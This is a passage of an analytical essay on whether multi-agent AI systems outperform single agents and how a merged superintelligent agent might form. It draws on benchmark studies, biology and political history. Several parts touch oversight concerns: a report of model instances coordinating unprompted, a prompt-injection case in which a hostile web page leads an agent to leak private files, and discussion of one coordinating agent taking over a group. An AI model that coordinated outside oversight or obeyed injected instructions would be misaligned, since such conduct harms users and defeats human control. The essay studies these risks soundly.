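Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the strongest claim of the three. They argue that systems of specialised agents are necessary to master the full variety of real tasks, and they offer a proof that such systems learn more efficiently than a single model.

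The proof starts from the error a single model makes when it has to compromise between tasks. Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter, which should be 0 for one task and 1 for another, and the error on each task is the square of the distance from the best setting. A single model does best at 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on each task, while two specialised models would make no errors. But a model with more parameters could identify the task first and respond differently to each. Liao and colleagues later assume a model large enough to fit all its training examples exactly, and such a model doesn't have to compromise on them.

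The next step compares how quickly errors shrink with more training. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *K* the number of specialists. Let *D* be the number of dimensions needed to describe the data for all the tasks together, and *d* the largest number needed within any one task. If a router always sends each question to the right specialist, then, ignoring constants,

error of the single model = N^(−1/D),

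error of the specialists = K × N^(−1/d).

With ten specialists, *D* = 12, *d* = 3 and a million examples, the single model's error is 0.32 and the specialists' error is 0.10. With a trillion examples, the single model's error falls to 0.1 and the specialists' error falls to 0.001.

This comparison is unfair to the single model because Liao and colleagues assume that each task's examples occupy only a few dimensions, but calculate the single model's error as if its examples filled all twelve. A single model could benefit from the same structure. For example, if it answers each question by copying the answer to the most similar training example, and the examples lie along a line, its error depends on how closely they are spaced on that line, however many dimensions surround it. In the example above, no task's examples fill more than three dimensions, so the single model's error would also shrink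 as N^(−1/3), and more data would no longer widen the specialists' lead.

The result is also weaker than Liao and colleagues' claim that the specialists' error falls exponentially faster as *N* grows, because the ratio of the two errors is only a power of *N*. In the example, reducing that ratio to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. Larger groups don't do better under the formula either, because doubling *K* doubles the specialists' error, and a router that makes mistakes adds more. Liao and colleagues describe the specialists' part of the error as falling when *K* rises, but that would require finer division to make each task simpler, which the formula doesn't include.

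Even a sound version of the proof wouldn't require separate agents. A *mixture of experts* is a single model whose internal router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts. Liao and colleagues accept that it works on the same principle as a group of separate agents, though they expect the group to be more flexible because its members can use tools and work through several steps. In both cases a designer divides the work, and the theory doesn't describe specialists with goals that would lead them to refuse their share.

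### Groups as one path among several

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes four ways to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which it means a system more capable than large organisations of people. The four are larger models with more data and computing power, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and AI that speeds up AI research. These can happen at the same time and help one another. Each agent in the groups would already be an AGI, so the report leaves open how the first AGI would arise.

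Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways in which agents can gain from working as a group. The first is parallel work. Ten identical agents can read ten reports in the time one agent takes to read one, but one agent with enough time could read them all. The second is combining different skills, as when an engineer and a lawyer draw up a contract for a bridge that neither could have written alone. Genewein and colleagues say that the gains in today's AI groups often come from parallel work. The specialists in these groups are often the same general model with different instructions, and the researchers don't know to what extent such similar agents can achieve more together than separately.

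Parallel work is a source of power, since a system that does in a day what would take a person a year could win many contests. But an agent can work in parallel by running more copies of itself, so it doesn't need a partner.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Five agents that each answer a question once do about five times the work of one agent that answers it once. They might do better even without communicating, so a fair test has to give the single agent the same resources.

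In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and group design, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. Some groups had a coordinator, some had members that communicated directly, and others had both or neither.

| Type of task | Change in score compared with a single agent |
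|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% with a coordinator |
| Web navigation | +9.2% with direct communication between members |
| Planning in a game | −39% to −70%, depending on the design |

These changes are relative, so a gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. Groups did very well at financial analysis, which Tomašev and colleagues also use as their example, and its parts are fairly easy to do separately. In the planning tasks, each step depended on earlier ones. Agents that divided the work had to use part of their fixed budget to keep one another informed, which left less for planning.

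Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a task set. This suggests that groups will help less as models improve. However, the statistical model behind that finding explains only about 37% of the variation in scores. It was better at predicting which design would work best, and was right in 87% of the cases the researchers had set aside for testing.

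Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the amount of thinking more directly. Each question required linking several facts, such as where an author was born and who was mayor of that city. A single agent could use the whole budget of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the main group design, a planner divided the question into steps, several workers shared the budget, and another agent combined their results. Tran and Kiela also tried debates and three other designs.

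Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every thinking budget above the smallest. With 500 tokens for thinking, the single agent averaged 39% correct, against 38% for debate and 37.6% for the planned steps. With only 100 tokens, debate averaged 37% and the single agent 29%, though neither had room for much useful reasoning.

Groups scored higher in some cases. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a thinking budget of 500 tokens, debate and planned steps both got 66% on one set of questions, while the single agent got 60%. But Gemini doesn't follow the budget exactly. It showed less thinking than requested when it answered in a single call and more when several calls shared the budget, which may have given the groups an advantage.

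Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that members of a group produce from *C*. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who has the whole file can always write the summary, but someone who has only the summary can't recover what it leaves out. An ideal single agent can therefore do at least as well as a group that works from messages.

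Unlike an ideal reader, a real model can overlook an important sentence in a long document, so a good summary may help it more than the full text. Tran and Kiela therefore expect groups to catch up with single agents when the material is long or full of distractions. The theorem also assumes that the single agent has all the information the group has, but independent agents often know different things, which is one of the main reasons for them to cooperate.

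### When discussion makes a group worse

Several independent answers can be useful without any discussion. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies to separate the effect of communication from the effect of answering more than once. Groups beat a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times, typically with the most common answer chosen. Across all comparisons with single agents allowed several answers, groups scored about 4 percentage points lower on average. The nine studies include those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim, Gu and colleagues, so the audit does not independently confirm their results.

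Choi and colleagues (2025), whose results the audit includes, compared voting with one form of debate across 14 pairings of a model with a test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a majority vote among five agents' answers was right 74.7% of the time. When the same five agents read one another's answers and debated before deciding, they were right 71.5% of the time. Debate was therefore 4.5 points more accurate than a single answer, but 3.2 points less accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers.

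Debate also uses a lot of text, because each agent has to read what the others wrote. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and answers make up a fraction *r* of the tokens in an ordinary question and answer, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. Five agents that debate for two rounds with *r* = ½ use as many tokens as 20 separate answers.

A simple model shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer has a 20% chance of correcting it, while an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of being talked out of it. If half the agents start out right, 55% are right after one round. If 80% start out right, only 76% are right afterwards, because there are more correct agents to mislead and fewer wrong ones to correct. With these chances, discussion lowers accuracy when more than two-thirds of the agents start out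 right and raises it when fewer do. In general, if *a* is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and *b* the chance of abandoning a right one, the threshold is a / (a + b).

This may partly explain why Kim, Gu and colleagues found that groups helped less when a single agent was already doing well. The model is crude, since in a real debate the chance of changing one's mind should depend on how many others disagree.

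Communication should help more when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and must say whether the number of heads is odd. One agent, or two that share what they saw, can only guess, but all three together can be certain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on a task with similarly divided evidence. The debaters did better than a non-communicating group that had a smaller budget, but worse than a control group that received mismatched messages, and worse than random guessing among four choices. Agents with different evidence still have to pass on the right facts and use them well.

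*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that the number of tokens each agent used to build web applications was lowest with about eight agents, then rose as more joined. As with the computers in Gunther's formula, adding agents eventually increased the work of coordinating them. A larger group could still be worth the extra tokens if it did better work, so *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares groups with a single agent on both accuracy and token use under the same conditions.

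None of these experiments reproduces a cooperative phase. The members of each group in Tran and Kiela's tests ran on the same model, and Kim, Gu and colleagues compared groups with single agents of the same measured ability. The members also worked on a common task, in groups that researchers had assembled. The experiments mainly test whether dividing one job among several agents helps, not whether agents with different goals gain by cooperating. Models such as Gemini 2.5 are also well behind the best systems of autumn 2026, which may be better both at coordinating and at working alone.

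### One model trained on a group's work

A group that outperforms a single agent could still be useful only temporarily, because developers can train a single model on the group's output. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar method in DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. The network then learned to suggest the moves that the search had chosen, which improved the next search.

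Developers could replace the search with a group of agents. The group would work on many problems, and the developers would keep its best answers and train one model to produce similar answers directly. If a debate takes as much computation as 20 separate answers, the developers would use that computation during training instead of every time someone used the model.

This has limits. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models can stop improving, or get worse, when developers repeatedly train them on their own unfiltered output. Selecting the output carefully seems to help. A trained model also can't reproduce an answer that depended on new information held by different members. In the coin example, it could learn to count heads but would still have to find out how the coins had landed.

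If a model were trained on a group's output, the group would be more like the model's teachers than its parts, because the agents could all shut down afterwards without the model losing anything. Cooperation would have helped to produce a powerful agent, but the cooperating agents would not have merged into it. If this supported the claim that a group must come first, nearly every language model would support it too, because language models learn from text that many people wrote.

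### Several viewpoints inside one model

A single AI model may sometimes be able to produce the kind of exchange that groups have. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) claims that these models simulate conversations between several viewpoints, and that this helps explain why they reason well.

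Researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison. They used another model to look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions (by 34.5 percentage points), shift its viewpoint (by 21.3 points) and reconcile conflicting views (by 19.1 points). These differences are adjusted for the length of the reasoning and the problem being solved. In a chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 objected to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

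Experiments, as well as comparisons of transcripts, suggest that this helps. When the researchers strengthened an internal pattern linked to expressions of surprise in conversation in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, the model's accuracy improved. They also trained models with about three billion parameters, or learned numbers, and rewarded them only for correct answers in the proper format. The models began to question themselves and change viewpoint more often. Models that had first learned from text written as a conversation improved faster than those that had learned from monologues, especially early in training.

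Whether this amounts to a "society" is less clear. When a person checking their work writes "wait, that can't be right", few people would say that two agents are present. The model that identified the different voices agreed fairly well with a human judge, but both applied the same categories, so their agreement does not show that the voices are separate agents.

Evans and colleagues treat this result as evidence that intelligence is social even within one mind. It seems to give at least as much support to the view that a single agent will succeed alone. In the search argument, the main advantage of groups was their diversity, and here one model appears to produce some diversity by itself. The voices run on the same network, have no separate rewards, and couldn't leave. They may also share the network's mistakes, so they can't entirely replace independent judgement.

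### Groups without a single designer

The agents in a real patchwork could have different owners and instructions. For example, a customer's travel program would bargain for a low price, while an airline's program would bargain for a high one. If such agents traded with one another and later came under common control, that would be much closer to a merger of independent agents than anything in the experiments above. Tomašev and colleagues think common standards for communication between agents could make such trade easy. Agents may not need instructions to form a group, since METR reported in August 2026 that many instances in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated without being told to.

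Developers might also choose groups for safety even when a single agent would be more capable. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend dividing work among agents with deliberately limited abilities and permissions. For example, an office assistant should not let the same agent read both private files and untrusted web pages and also send messages freely, because a hostile page could trick that agent into sending the files to an outsider. People can find and contain a failure more easily when the agents are separate.

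Hyland and colleagues don't claim that groups are always better, and they accept that this design gives less general ability for the same computing power. This counts somewhat against the idea that powerful agents must begin as groups, because a less cautious developer could get more ability from a single agent. Groups could still be common if laws required them or if customers refused to trust anything else.

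Hyland and colleagues also warn that if the coordinating agent needed broad abilities and access to everything the others knew, it would become the kind of single powerful agent that the design was supposed to avoid. Such a system would have begun as a group, but it would have become one agent because one member took over the rest, much as Athens did with its allies, rather than because the members merged.

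## What the parts keep after unification

Athens's allies lost control of their league within a few decades, so starting out cooperatively doesn't guarantee much about what comes later. A group that becomes one agent may treat its members well or badly, and it may treat outsiders differently.

### Selection for cooperators

Many people who worry about AI expect agents that plan and seek power to outcompete everything else in the long run. Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, finds it at least as plausible that selection favours cooperators, though he calls his argument very speculative. He compares how much living matter each species controls, leaving aside bacteria, plants and fungi as too simple or too slow. Humans and social insects stand out. Humans make up roughly half the mass of all large animals, and social insects make up most of the mass of insects, though they are only about 2% of insect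 species. Ants can't plan, so planning doesn't explain their success, but like humans they can work together in thousands or millions.

However, most of the remaining mass of large animals is livestock, which people cooperate to raise and then eat. Vendrov's figures are some evidence that cooperation within a species brings power, but not that it makes the species cooperative towards other species.

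A commenter on Vendrov's argument similarly said that in every case they could think of, including complex cells, tribes and insect colonies, cooperators formed a group with a boundary and faced fierce competition from outside it. Vendrov replied that symbiosis is common in nature. Legumes and their root bacteria, for example, cooperate without becoming one organism. But these partners have different things to exchange, whereas two groups of the same species usually want the same food and land.

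### Ants within and across borders

Argentine ants in California seem to fit the commenter's claim very well. *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* (Moffett, 2012) describes one colony that extends 1,000 km from San Francisco to the Mexican border. An ant moved from one end to the other joins the local workers after at most a brief inspection. Near San Diego, this colony meets three others along borders only centimetres wide, and ants that cross these borders seldom survive. The biologist Melissa Thomas collected dead workers every week along short stretches of border and estimated from them that fighting around one of the smaller colonies killed at least 15 million workers in six months (Seethaler, 2006, *Invasive Ants Territorial When Neighbors Are Not Kin*).

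Thomas's team found that ants fought genetically different ants but not genetically similar ones, regardless of how far apart their nests were. Peace inside the colony leaves more workers free to find food and raise young, so it probably makes the colony a stronger opponent.

The ant example supports the commenter's view partly because of how biologists define a colony. Moffett defines a society as a cooperative group whose members recognise and reject outsiders, so a group that welcomed everyone would not count as a society. Some researchers prefer to count each cluster of nests as a separate colony, and by that definition the same ants would be an example of peace among many groups.

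Groups that keep separate identities are a fairer test. *The evolution of intergroup cooperation* (Rodrigues, Barker and Robinson, 2023) reports that such groups very rarely help one another, except among humans, bonobos and some ants. Bonobos sometimes share meat with neighbouring groups. The paper also presents a model in which two groups tolerate each other while they attack a third.

Suppose three neighbouring groups have two members each, and an individual left in peace has a reproductive success of 1. If two groups attack the third, they have an 80% chance of winning, which raises each attacker's success to 1.5. If they lose, they all die. An attacker can therefore expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, a gain of 0.2. If the four attackers are related to one another by ½, the gain to one attacker's genes is

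0.2 × (1 + 3 × ½) = 0.5.

Selection favours the attack if the third group is unrelated to the attackers. If its two members are also related to the attackers by ½, the loss from their deaths, weighted by relatedness, is 2 × ½ × 1 = 1, and selection favours leaving them alone. In the model, established groups therefore tend to tolerate their relatives and attack newcomers. The alliance may not last if newcomers stop arriving, because the groups would have no one to unite against.

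Not every boundary is hostile. Cooney, Vitikainen and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of aggression and apparent altruism towards intruders in a primitive termite*, studied a species whose workers can recognise members of foreign colonies. The workers were no more aggressive towards these intruders, and were more cooperative. Boundaries can also move. *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants* describes experiments in which hostile colonies of Argentine ants sometimes fused, more readily when they were similar, and sometimes one colony wiped out the other. The commenter seems right about a strong tendency, but wrong to suggest that it has no exceptions.

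### States at home and abroad

States show the same tendency. The American states have fought one war among themselves since 1789, while their union took land from Native American nations and, in 1848, from Mexico. The German states stopped fighting one another after 1871 and then fought two world wars together. Switzerland has fought no foreign war since 1815, but its neighbours have been much stronger, and before that its cantons conquered land when they could.

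Unification also makes larger wars possible. *Ants Humans and the Lessons of War* (2025) estimates that both ant and human societies move from raids to full-scale war when they have between 10,000 and a few tens of thousands of members.

Individuals favour their own state too. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, studied this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. People favoured their fellow nationals in 39 of the 42 countries, according to *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*. This preference does not stop people from dealing with foreigners, and international trade is now larger than ever.

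According to Vendrov, selection should favour cooperation when powerful agents deal with one another repeatedly and each can hurt the others but not easily destroy them. A singleton would have no such rivals, so even if it had become powerful by cooperating, it would no longer have this reason to cooperate with outsiders. How it treated them would depend on whether it cared about them.

### The genes that mitochondria kept

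The bacterium that became the mitochondrion probably had thousands of genes for making proteins. Mammalian mitochondria use at least 1,500 different proteins, according to *MitoCOGs*, but in most animals mitochondrial DNA has the genes for only 13, and the rest are in the nucleus. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024) gives a range from about 67 such genes in the mitochondrial DNA of one single-celled species to two in another. Some parasites that live without oxygen have lost all their mitochondrial DNA.

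Moving a gene from the mitochondria to the nucleus saves energy, because a cell has many copies of its mitochondrial DNA. The move can also make it harder for harmful mutations to build up. Biologists have two leading explanations for why some genes stayed in the mitochondria anyway.

One explanation is that some proteins repel water, which makes them hard to move through the mitochondrion's membranes. If the cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion, they may also end up in the wrong place.

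The other is local control. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* illustrates it with a plant cell that has about 100 plastids. If one plastid needs more of a protein to keep its electrons flowing properly and the gene is in the nucleus, the nucleus can only increase the supply to all 100. A plastid with its own copy of the gene can correct the problem before harmful chemicals build up. Mitochondria also depend on a controlled flow of electrons.

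There is evidence for both. Veeraragavan and colleagues describe a comparison of thousands of mitochondrial genomes, in which genes were more likely to stay if their proteins repelled water or sat near the centre of the structures that release energy. Models based on such features also predicted which genes biologists could move to the nucleus in the laboratory. Johnston (2024), in *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model*, applies the approach to bacteria that came to live inside other cells more recently. Species in changeable environments tend to keep more mitochondrial genes, and parasites that live inside other organisms keep fewer, which supports local control. *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes* adds that mitochondria lose their genomes when they stop using oxygen to release energy.

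Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (*Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, 2024) consider both explanations incomplete. They argue that moving a gene to the nucleus usually harms the cell at first, because the cell then has to make the right amount of the protein and get it to the right place. The move can therefore become established only by chance, most easily in small populations whose mitochondria mutate quickly. This would help explain why one gene has moved at least 16 times and another never has, and why most major lineages have kept much the same set of mitochondrial genes for a very long time.

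On any of these accounts, the genes stayed because they were still useful or because removing them would do harm, not because the bacterium had bargaining power when it joined the host. They give the mitochondrion little influence, since they mainly help run the energy supply. Mitochondrial genes can still act against the nucleus in some cases, as they do in male-sterile plants.

### Votes that states and cantons kept

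American states got their protection through bargaining. Article V of the Constitution, quoted in Constitution Annotated's *Overview of Article V, Amending the Constitution* (2022), lets three-quarters of the states ratify an amendment, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* explains that this is the only permanent limit on amendments in the text, since the other expired in 1808. The rule protects equality rather than a particular number of senators, so an amendment could give every state one senator or three.

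In 1787 the small states could still refuse to join. Benjamin Lieber argues, in a law article in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, that equal votes in the Senate were a necessary compromise to bring them in. Small states still have equal votes, though they no longer have the bargaining strength that won them. In 1790 the largest state had more than ten times as many people as the smallest, and today it has nearly seventy times as many. Wyoming, now the smallest, did not exist when the states made the bargain.

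The state governments did lose control over their senators, however. State legislatures chose them until 1913, when an amendment gave that choice to the voters. The states kept their equal votes in the Senate.

In Switzerland, an amendment to the federal constitution needs a majority of the voters and a majority of the cantons. In 1866, 50.4% of voters supported a proposal on weights and measures, but it failed because the cantons opposed it 12½ to 9½ (some cantons count as half). Abolishing this double majority would itself take a double majority, so the cantons can lose their veto only if most of them agree. This protection is weaker than the American guarantee because no single canton can block the change.

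The defeated Catholic cantons had little bargaining strength in 1848. But the winning cantons had their own governments to protect, and they could hardly have created a federal state without one another. The double majority therefore probably resulted more from bargaining among the winners than from concessions the losers could demand.

Special powers that a member state negotiates in a constitution last only as long as that constitution. Bavaria, for example, lost the powers it had negotiated in the German Empire soon after the empire collapsed in 1918.

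### Founders with extra votes

A founder can sell most of a company and still control it by keeping shares with extra votes. If the founder owns a fraction *s* of the shares and each of those carries *k* votes, while every other share carries one, the founder's fraction of the votes is

ks / (ks + 1 − s).

With ten votes per share, a founder who owns 10% of the company has about 53% of the votes. Google's founders kept ten-vote shares when the company went public in 2004. The company's charter sets out these rights, and other shareholders generally can't reduce them without the consent of the holders of the ten-vote shares.

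Founders get such terms because they can bargain hard when investors want to buy in, and they can keep those terms after they themselves stop being useful. Henry Ford died in 1947, but his descendants still have 40% of the votes in Ford with about 2% of its shares. Alibaba, a Chinese internet company, ties influence more closely to usefulness. A partnership made up largely of its senior managers can nominate most of the board, and most partners lose that role when they leave the company.

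Founders who sell their company without such rights may keep very little influence. The founders of WhatsApp, a messaging service, opposed advertising. Facebook bought the company in 2014 and gave one founder a seat on its board, but Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of Facebook's votes through special shares. Both founders had left by 2018, and WhatsApp began to show advertisements in 2025.

### How influence depends on the route

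In a merger by agreement, the constituents can set terms while they are still able to refuse. To protect those terms afterwards, states and shareholders rely on courts and on people's willingness to obey them, but AI systems might be able to build the terms into the merged agent's goals. If two systems agreed on weights for their goals, the new agent would pursue both sets of goals even after it no longer needed either system. If the agent's goals and the weights stayed fixed, this would protect the two systems better than Senate seats protect Wyoming or shares protect a founder. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the weights would not stay fixed.

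Agents absorbed by force have much less to bargain with and usually keep only what the victor finds useful. Prussia left many German governments in place because they were useful to it. Vendrov points out that the Persian and Roman empires let the peoples they ruled keep their religions and customs, though another commenter added that this applied only if they surrendered. A digital agent that could copy its rivals' skills might have less reason to be lenient.

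Copies with the same goals have nothing to protect from one another until those goals diverge. The original agent could decide in advance how much say a changed copy would have. An agent that grows alone has no constituents, and any subagents it creates have only the powers it gives them. It might use something like Ngo's votes and auctions because they lead to better decisions, but it would have no obligation to do so.

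An agent that began as a merger does not protect outsiders because of that origin, though it may keep a procedure for admitting them. The United States has admitted 37 states since the original thirteen and given each two senators, but the Native American nations that already lived on that land received no seats of their own.
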